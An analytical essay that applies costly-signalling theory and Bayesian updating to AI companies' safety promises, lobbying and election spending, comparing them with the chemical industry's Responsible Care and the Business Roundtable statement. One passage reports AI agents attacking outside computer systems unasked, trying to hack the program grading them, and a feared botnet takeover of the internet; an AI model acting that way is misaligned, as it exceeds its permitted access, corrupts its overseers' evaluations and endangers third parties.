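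Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that shows intentions because someone without those intentions would not find it worth doing. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains the value of a degree this way. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier to finish a hard course, a degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

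### When an act is informative

An expensive act isn't automatically a good signal. It has to be affordable for a responsible company and too expensive for an irresponsible one. If b is what a company gains when people believe it is responsible, the act separates the two kinds of company when

cost to a responsible company < b < cost to an irresponsible company.

The costs can differ because a responsible company already wanted to do part of what the signal requires. Suppose each month of delay costs an AI company $100 million, and people will believe a company is careful if it holds back a new model for three months. A careful company would have spent two of those months on tests anyway, so the signal costs it only $100 million extra. A careless company would have launched at once, so the signal costs it $300 million. If being believed is worth $200 million in contracts and recruits, only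 the careful company will wait the full three months.

The signal fails if being believed becomes so valuable that a careless company would wait too. This could happen when a company is about to sell shares to the public and might gain $1 billion from a reputation for care. Observers should therefore give less weight to good behaviour when a company has most to gain from being seen to behave well.

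Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI developers and argues that declarations of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave better than the companies that don't. Rosenstock suggests asking how easily a company could send a signal without behaving as the signal implies. Signals that require little sacrifice are easy to fake, but a company that sacrifices a great deal to send one may not survive against its competitors. Questioning a signal doesn't mean accusing the sender of lying, since even a sincere statement is uninformative if insincere companies make it too.

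### How far to change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this more exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the observer's odds, before seeing the evidence, that a company is responsible. The likelihood ratio is the share of responsible companies that would produce the evidence, divided by the share of other companies that would. Take an observer who starts at even odds, or 50 per cent, and some invented figures:

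| Evidence | Responsible companies | Other companies | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a safety statement | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Makes no statement | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Performs a costly act | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| Doesn't perform it | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 36% |

The statement barely changes the observer's judgment, because nearly all companies make it, whether or not they are responsible. Refusing to make it would be more informative. The costly act is good evidence when a company performs it, but its absence proves little, because half of the responsible companies don't perform it.

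A company that has published one safety statement will publish others for the same reasons, so ten statements are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent. Ten independent statements would raise the observer's confidence to about 75 per cent. If instead 99 per cent of responsible companies and 98 per cent of the others make each further statement after the first, all ten together raise it to 55 per cent, hardly further than the first did. The same caution applies to bad news, such as the allegations against Sam Altman.

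Nobody has real figures for the table because there are only a few frontier companies. The formula is still useful as a reminder to ask how likely a company that didn't care would have been to do the same thing. People who admire a company tend to ask only whether a caring company would have done it.

It also shows how much evidence is needed when the risks are large. If relying on a company makes sense only at 99.9 per cent confidence, an observer who starts at even odds needs to see five independent acts, each as strong as the one in the table. Few companies have performed five costly acts, and even fewer have done so for reasons unrelated to one another.

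### Four kinds of cost

The most useful sorting of such acts comes from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its three authors, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, borrowed the scheme from the study of international relations, where governments have long had to work out whether a rival's promises mean anything. The report describes four kinds of cost:

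- Tied hands are public commitments that cost something only if the company breaks them, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are ones that the company pays at the start and can't recover, such as money spent on a testing laboratory.
- Instalment costs fall due over time, as when a company lets outsiders verify its conduct year after year.
- Reducible costs come at the start too, but the company can earn them back. Research into making models easier to interpret, for example, may also produce a better product.

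Most safety promises by AI companies are attempts to bind themselves, which works only if somebody will punish a breach. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Nine months later, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Dropping the pledge may have hurt Anthropic's reputation, but it didn't put investors off.

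A sunk cost is harder to fake because the company has already spent the money, but it does little to restrain the company afterwards. A company that has built an expensive laboratory can still ignore the results. Instalments are better evidence of continuing commitment, though only up to the latest payment. Reducible costs are the weakest of the four as evidence of goodwill, because a purely commercial company might make the same investment.

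*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further problems. The paper is about how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the problems apply to companies too. First, power shifts, so an aggressive state could behave well until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word. The penalty for breaking it therefore has to exceed everything the state could gain later. Similarly, a company that gives up $1 billion today to look responsible may be making a sensible investment if it expects AI to be worth trillions. Second, the standard theory assumes that a sender's character stays the same, but people leave, and those who stay can change their minds as power comes within reach.

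### The delayed release of Claude

The CSET report's main example of a costly signal from an AI company was Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. Anthropic had trained a first version by spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It kept the model for internal safety research, saying it didn't want to speed up the AI race, and released Claude only in March 2023. The report counted this as an instalment cost because Anthropic lost potential revenue for as long as it waited. It contrasted Anthropic's patience with the rush that ChatGPT had set off.

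Toner was then a director of OpenAI, and Altman complained to colleagues that the comparison had hurt the company. If anything, her position makes the praise more credible, since a director has little to gain from flattering a competitor.

The delay had a real commercial cost, since ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world and Anthropic might have got there first. But a careless company could also have had reasons to wait. Anthropic was small and would have struggled to serve millions of users. Google was large, but it also had an unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, and its executives worried that a public mistake would damage the company's reputation. So the delay's likelihood ratio should be above one, but probably below five.

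Anthropic's restraint did not last. It released Claude on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat GPT-4 on most of the common tests. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race.

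Anthropic can fairly say that it delayed Claude's release to avoid starting a race, and that this reason no longer applied once OpenAI had started one. That explanation makes the delay consistent with goodwill, but it also means the delay was never evidence that Anthropic would hold back during a race. In 2022 the company gave up the chance of revenue from an untested product, whereas a similar delay now would cost it revenue it already knows how to earn.

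Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a company can raise the industry's safety standards most effectively when it is in the lead, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is constrained by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic's supporters most readily cite its refusal to drop limits on military use, which led the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk.

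### The founders' giving pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity in the company, as Fortune reported in October 2026. In CSET's terms, the pledge begins as tied hands. It costs the founders nothing when they make it, but breaking it would be embarrassing because it is public, specific and easy to remember. It becomes a sunk cost as they transfer the shares, or a series of instalments if they spread the gifts over years. Some of the cost is reducible, because donors can get tax relief and gratitude in return.

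The pledge is decent evidence that the founders aren't mainly after a life of luxury, although a fifth of a very large fortune would still pay for one. It is much weaker evidence about how they will run Anthropic. Suppose a founder with shares worth $10 billion is considering a delay that would cut their value by a tenth. Without the pledge, the founder would lose $1 billion. With it, the founder would lose $200 million and the founder's chosen charities would lose $800 million. A founder who cares about those charities as much as about personal wealth has as much reason to avoid the delay as before, and will find it easier to feel good about avoiding it.

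The pledge also doesn't require the founders to give up control. Fortune notes that they can donate their shares without losing their majority of votes on most company decisions. The pledge should somewhat reduce the worry about greed, but it is irrelevant to the worry that sincere people will take excessive risks because they trust their own judgement.

Other AI leaders have made similar promises. Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge, a commitment to give away at least half of one's wealth, in 2012, and Altman signed it in 2024. Anthropic's founders promised a larger share, but people who distrust Musk or Altman have not generally changed their minds because of a pledge. To be consistent, they should treat Anthropic's founders in much the same way.

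### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Warnings are harder to judge. A chief executive who says the company's product could be catastrophic seems to be speaking against their own interest, and people usually believe such statements. Chief executives gave many warnings of this kind in the summer and autumn of 2026.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but didn't ask any company to use it. In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, went further by resigning and publicly calling for a pause. Giving up a job at a company that is about to go public is a costly signal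 of Coxon's sincerity, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argued for two reasons that the industry now had to slow the growth of its models' abilities. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

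The other three leading companies responded the same day, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Early in the afternoon, Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed work.

According to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, the four companies had endorsed "a potential pause". That is stronger than what Amodei proposed. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and most of the plan had conditions attached:

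- Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. It committed to this alone, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needed the other companies, and for some measures the government, because competitors who agree to hold back can break competition law.
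- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei also said the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. This is a serious consideration, but nobody can measure the lead exactly, so a company that wanted to speed up again could always say the lead had shrunk.

Altman attached fewer conditions. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. He had just said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Later that month, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, ABC News reported in *Anthropic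 and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

On 14 September, President Trump called the whole idea a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed. The essay, which is sympathetic to Amodei, also says that Musk gave up nothing by offering his three words. That seems right, since Musk had also signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, and he announced xAI that July.

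### Alarm, promotion and regulatory capture

The simplest explanation of Amodei's warning is that he meant it. He was working on AI risk in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and he had published a 20,000-word warning in January 2026, which Kahn discussed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026). Even some opponents of his plan accept that he is sincere. Karpf, who has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, writes that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he is saying.

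Warnings can also be bad for business. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, points out that by the 1930s airlines avoided any hint of danger in their advertisements, including pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work. On this view, a company that keeps talking about safety reminds its customers of accidents. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the four companies' endorsements, which is unwelcome for a company preparing to sell shares.

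But airlines are a poor comparison in one respect, because a warning that a model could take over the internet also advertises that it is extremely good at working with computers. Nobody wants to fly in a plane because it could crash. Gioino herself notes that Anthropic's reputation for safety has reassured corporate buyers, and Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay read partly as "a positioning statement".

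The more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued repeatedly that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Rules can also have this effect without a slowdown. If complying with a safety law costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half.

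Karpf makes a version of this charge from the opposite political direction. He wants stricter regulation, and objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring every company to adopt the tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

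Companies can benefit from warnings in other ways. Members of Congress were pressing for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms already happening, such as the use of AI in warfare.

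Anthropic answered questions about its motives by saying that it had called for regulation for several years. The company therefore can't have invented the position for its share sale, but this doesn't rebut Karpf's claim that Anthropic has consistently called for the kind of regulation that helps it.

The investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, and that the proposals would also be good for Amodei's business in the long run. This is probably the most sensible view. Sincerity and self-interest can coexist, though people often argue as if they had to choose between them. A dentist who recommends a filling will profit from it, but the patient may still need one. Likewise, a company's gain from describing a danger doesn't make the danger less real, and a rule isn't bad just because a large company can afford to follow it.

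The profit does affect how much readers can learn about the company from the warning. If a cynical executive in Amodei's position would have published much the same essay, its likelihood ratio is close to one, and readers should keep their prior opinion of Anthropic. This seems to be roughly what happened. Karpf remarks that people who think of Amodei as the good AI executive will read the essay as responsible leadership, and those who think he is a huckster will read it as more of the same.

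The same test should apply to the critics, whose interests don't refute their arguments either. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and companies that sell chips or rely on cheap open models would lose money in a slowdown.

### What would tell the readings apart

One test is whether a company proposes rules that would hurt it more than its rivals. Amodei did better on this test in his second essay, published on 30 November. He proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Such a rule would bind whoever had the strongest model and give the others time to catch up. He also wrote that states should remain mostly free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that obeying a safety law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would normally want the opposite on both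 points. Still, proposing a law is easy, and a company's conduct when legislators are drafting one is better evidence.

Another test is whether a company's position changes when its interests do. Anthropic's record on this is less flattering. Amodei writes that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and he called for one when Anthropic was ahead. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. That is a reasonable argument, and he could have made it whether Anthropic was ahead or behind, but a cynic would have predicted the same change. The September essay also says that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if that is true, supporting it is not a costly signal.

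Acting alone is more informative. On the night of Amodei's first essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know this was a bid for regulatory capture. In the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). If the gap is three months, a six-week delay would set Anthropic back by up to half of that.

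The true cost is lower, though. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, and that Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic can also offset part of the cost, because customers will pay for a more secure and better-behaved model. But Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security, which is harder to explain as a gesture.

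Anthropic also adopted its own experimental waiting period of 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to require. A sincere company might well do less alone than it would if its rivals had to do the same, but so might a company that wanted credit for a principle without giving up much for it.

Timing makes these actions harder to judge. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to affect the price of the offering. OpenAI's decision to postpone its own share sale looks more expensive, but the company was losing ground to Anthropic in an uncertain market and might have waited anyway. OpenAI's pause in training is hard to assess without knowing how long it lasted or what the company had planned to train.

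That last difficulty applies to Anthropic too. A delay is a sacrifice only if the company would otherwise have gone ahead, and a company that was short of chips could describe the wait as prudence. The embedded evaluators could help check this if they saw the original training schedule and published what they found. A rival releasing a stronger model while Anthropic was still waiting would be an even better test, because a company that only wanted to look careful would then have a strong reason to start training.

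## Stated goodwill compared with lobbying and with the record of other industries

Companies rarely delay a training run, so people who trust one usually have to reason from what its leaders say. Laid out step by step, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The company says it cares about preventing a catastrophe.
2. It is sincere.
3. Its care governs its decisions.
4. So it will act safely.

The first premise is usually true, but it matters who is speaking. The Future of Life Institute has collected statements by AI leaders. In one, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. In another, from the 2025 Paris AI summit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Google owns DeepMind, so Pichai's view may matter more than Hassabis's in deciding whether to trust DeepMind.

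The second premise is also often true. Even some of Dario Amodei's opponents think he means what he says. But sincerity achieves little if the third premise fails, as it does when opposing pressure from investors, competitors or the company's own lobbyists prevails. The conclusion doesn't quite follow even from all three premises, because people who care a great deal can still misjudge what is safe, or persuade themselves that the safest course is to build powerful AI before anyone else does.

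Doubts about each step compound. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent confident that a company is sincere, 60 per cent confident that a sincere company's care would govern its decisions under pressure, and 80 per cent confident that such a company would judge the risks correctly. Multiplying these gives a 43 per cent chance that the company's goodwill will lead it to act safely. The company might still act safely for other reasons, as Birch did out of fear of lawsuits.

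Lobbying is a good test of the third premise. AI companies often say they can't be as careful as they would like because rivals would overtake them. A law that binds every developer removes much of that problem, so a company whose care governs its decisions should welcome one, unless it has a good objection to that particular law.

### How the companies lobbied

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess their risks before release, submit to outside evaluation and report incidents. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later, is mainly about transparency. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also deal with frontier AI safety, and SB 315 includes independent audits. Federal pre-emption would override state laws like these. The table gives the positions the Future of Life Institute had recorded by June 2026.

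| | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Trade group opposed | No public position | Unclear; asked California to align with federal and global rules |
| RAISE Act (2025) | None recorded | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed | None recorded |
| Federal pre-emption (2025) | Opposed | Called for federal leadership and warned against state rules | Supported | Supported |
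| SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Endorsed |

Google, Meta and OpenAI all argued that SB 1047 would hold back innovation. OpenAI added that the bill would put US companies at a disadvantage, and Google said that state oversight could fragment regulation. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, objected to SB 53 because the disclosures it required could expose trade secrets or make security weaknesses worse. These objections have some merit, since complying with many different state laws would be a nuisance and published details of a company's defences can help attackers. But a company that dislikes having different rules in each state has a reason to want a single federal law of similar strength, so it is fair to ask whether it has pushed for one.

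OpenAI has a poor record of matching its lobbying to its stated concern about safety. In 2023 Sam Altman urged the Senate to license AI developers and require outside audits. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for US leadership in AI. A change of mind can explain only part of this shift. Altman may have become less worried, since in 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and by 2025 he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". If so, it was consistent for him to lobby less for safety laws. But OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it still treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic.

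OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315, a bill with independent audits, counts in its favour because the company had objected to outside evaluations in SB 1047 less than two years earlier. Reviewers for the institute gave OpenAI less credit because they thought it had backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month.

Anthropic's lobbying matches its words best, though not perfectly. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts Amodei's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority with Anthropic's lobbying for companies to face fines only after a catastrophe. The charge is serious because such fines do little about the largest risks. But ControlAI leaves out that Anthropic went on to help shape the final version of SB 1047, and that Amodei then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic may have made the bill both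 workable, as supporters can argue, and weaker, as critics can.

ControlAI also contrasts Anthropic's general support for testing and auditing with its lobbying against the testing and auditing in SB 1047. These positions can be consistent, because a company can want audits and think a particular bill would do them badly. They would conflict if the company found a fatal flaw in every bill. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, so the charge of inconsistency doesn't fit it well.

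It is also not clear that Anthropic reversed its position on federal pre-emption. In 2025 Amodei opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 later that year, it said that a federal law would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but that California had to act because the technology was moving so fast. The institute describes the preference for a federal law as a departure from Anthropic's earlier stance, but a company can prefer a federal law and still object to scrapping state laws before one exists.

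Elon Musk also acted in line with his warnings at least once, when he publicly supported SB 1047 while running xAI. Meta's opposition to safety laws was consistent with Mark Zuckerberg's description of deceptive AI as a longer-term, theoretical risk. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has called warnings of extreme risk a distraction tactic, so any lobbying he did against safety laws would not contradict his stated views. Such consistency is evidence of candour, but it is less reassuring when a company is consistent because it worries little about the risks.

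Meta has since changed its tone. Its 2026 safety framework gives catastrophic risks more attention, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads its superintelligence work, argued before joining that superintelligent systems could help rogue actors engineer biological weapons. A trade group that Meta belongs to still opposed SB 315 in 2026.

### The index's finding on rhetoric

In its AI Safety Index of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute concluded that the "reassuring public messaging" of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments an unreliable guide to what the companies do about safety.

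The reviewers based this finding on their reading of the companies' records, and nobody measured the size of the gap. For Google, they contrasted Hassabis's public warnings with a parent company they called "largely uncooperative on policy". For xAI, they contrasted Musk's personal statements with the company's silence on most bills. Their evidence on OpenAI included its shifting positions on state laws and its president's connection to an election group.

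Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI could kill everyone, and Hassabis has called deceptive AI incredibly dangerous. Such warnings reassure people only if they assume that a leader who is so worried must be taking care, which again means relying on the leader's goodwill.

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, although the institute contradicts itself on one point. Its reviewers fault OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but the evidence the institute gave them lists no public stance by the company on the bill. Most of the recent evidence on Google comes from positions its trade groups took. A member that doesn't publicly dissent bears some responsibility for its trade group's lobbying, but a letter from the company itself would be better evidence. Google did oppose SB 1047 in its own name. For xAI, the finding depends mainly on the company's silence, which could mean indifference or just a small policy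 staff.

The institute noticed a similar gap at Anthropic, which isn't one of the three companies. It observed that Amodei's warnings became sharper in early 2026 while the company weakened its promises. His lobbying therefore fits his words better than his company's safety policy does.

### Money in elections

In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future announced that it would put $100 million into US elections. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would back candidates friendly to AI in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. The group supports a national framework for AI. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) summarises the industry's argument that a patchwork of state rules could slow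 development. But according to the Future of Life Institute, the "burdensome regulation" the group campaigns against includes safety testing before release.

Most of the group's money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). That headline credits OpenAI with the group's victories, but Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, says the company doesn't directly fund any super PAC. The distinction is fair, since Brockman can spend his own money as he likes. But he would presumably have a say in whether OpenAI held back a dangerous model, so his politics are relevant to how it might decide.

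The sums are hard to establish. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS, a political news site, found $50.3 million in the super PAC's filing. Some of the difference may have gone to affiliated non-profits. Citation Needed, which tracks the spending, points out that one of them, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

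In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous website that cites official filings, reports that the group received another $30 million from undisclosed sources. It also lists two Meta committees, with $45 million and $20 million, that were not yet active. Meta's other committees had spent $1.9 million on state races in states such as Texas and Illinois.

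The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores gained support during the attacks, as Piper (2026) noted in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* the day before the vote, but he lost the election. According to Fortune (2026), groups favouring AI safety, including the one that Anthropic funds, spent $19 million to help him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, told both companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

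Anthropic's donation is more informative than a speech, because a company that didn't care about safety laws would have less reason to spend money supporting them. It would still have some reason if the laws burdened its rivals more than itself, so the donation doesn't refute the charge of regulatory capture. In Manhattan, at least, the side with the safety message also had more money.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

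Other industries have promised to look after the public for much longer, and researchers have checked the results. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that citizens and governments think are unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The US chemical industry was one of these. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

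The main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its ten principles and six codes included more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own pollution targets and reported on its own progress, much as AI companies set their own risk thresholds under the Seoul commitments. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". For most of the next decade, no outsider had to check the reports, and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

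*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the emissions that US law requires factories to report to track 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members.

Simply adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They took the weights from the government's rules on accidental spills, under which a company has to act on a single pound of the worst substances but on 5,000 pounds of relatively harmless ones. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given line of business, would normally emit:

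relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants. The researchers combined the scores for each company's plants and tracked the result from year to year.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped hide poor performance. If every company displays the same code, outsiders find it harder to identify poor performers, which can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

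The study qualifies its second result. When it compared each company with itself before and after joining or leaving Responsible Care, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies had joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. So the study doesn't establish that Responsible Care made its members worse, but it found no sign that joining made them better. It also didn't cover some parts of the codes, such as preparing for accidents.

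The industry replied in The Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a mandatory security programme that third parties verify. This is a good defence of the later programme, but it rather supports the criticism of the earlier one. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, the research had helped bring about the reform. He thinks the programmes that work have an outsider who can punish members and someone impartial who checks on them.

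### The Business Roundtable's promise to stakeholders

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement in which 181 of them promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Newspapers treated this as a historic change.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for the change in more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies in the original group. Over the next two years, 105 of the companies updated their corporate governance guidelines, which say what the board of directors is for. Only nine changed the language about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. When shareholders asked 26 of the companies to put the statement into practice, none accepted that it required any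 change. The companies often paid directors partly in stock, but Bebchuk and Tallarita found none that linked directors' pay to the treatment of employees or communities.

The Business Roundtable says that the best chief executives had long run their companies this way, and signed partly to challenge themselves to do more. If so, one wouldn't expect many new rules. A company can also treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines, so documents alone can't show whether it has.

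*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 signatories with a group of other companies, weighted to be similar in size and industry. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often and spent more on lobbying, and their carbon emissions were no better and sometimes worse. They did not improve on any of these measures relative to the other companies after signing, although the data covered only the first couple of years. Their legal records gave no sign that they had already been running their companies for everyone's benefit.

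Dammann and Lawrence (2024) present the main challenge in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. They argue that signing was a costly signal, because a chief executive who doesn't share the statement's values is more likely to act against them later and be publicly embarrassed. They found that signatories had higher scores for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and that signing predicted further improvement in the scores for employees and communities. Signatories were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

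Much of the disagreement is about measurement. Dammann and Lawrence took their scores from a commercial rating agency. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that such agencies rated the signatories highly, but they argue that the ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses about itself. Graders of AI companies face the same problem. Violations and emissions are better evidence of conduct than ratings, so the sceptics have the stronger case overall. However, the Russian result doesn't depend on the ratings, and it suggests that the signatures were slightly informative.

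### How far these cases apply to AI companies

The Roundtable's statement was so vague that companies could sign it and then say that nothing had to change, and no signatory needed to withdraw its support in public. The best AI promises are more precise. Anthropic's pledge to pause, for example, was specific enough that the company had to withdraw it in public.

AI companies also have different origins. The chemical industry's association began in the nineteenth century to protect its members from harmful regulation, and adopted Responsible Care after the public had turned against them. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company. These origins make it more likely that the AI companies' leaders are sincere. They give less support to the third premise, because a founding mission has to compete with the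 demands of investors who arrived later.

Staff can help hold a company to its mission. Good AI researchers are scarce and can find another job quickly, so a company that disgusts them has a lot to lose. But in November 2023 OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in order to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed in the name of the mission, and they succeeded. Employees can use that threat to get whatever they want, including to protect the value of the shares many of them own.

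The scale of the danger could also make AI executives more careful than chemical executives. A chemical executive could live far from the plant, but the head of an AI company could not escape a catastrophe that killed everyone. This is a strong selfish reason for caution. It is much weaker if the executive believes a rival will cause the catastrophe anyway, because holding back would then seem to give up the rewards without removing the danger.

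Promises are also less adequate when the risks are large. Chemical emissions can fall by half even if some companies cheat, because the careful companies' reductions still count, but one careless company may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If five companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of behaving safely, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent.

It would also be harder to find out who was cheating. King and Lenox had ten years of legally required emissions reports, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable figures exist for how close each AI company has come to a disaster.

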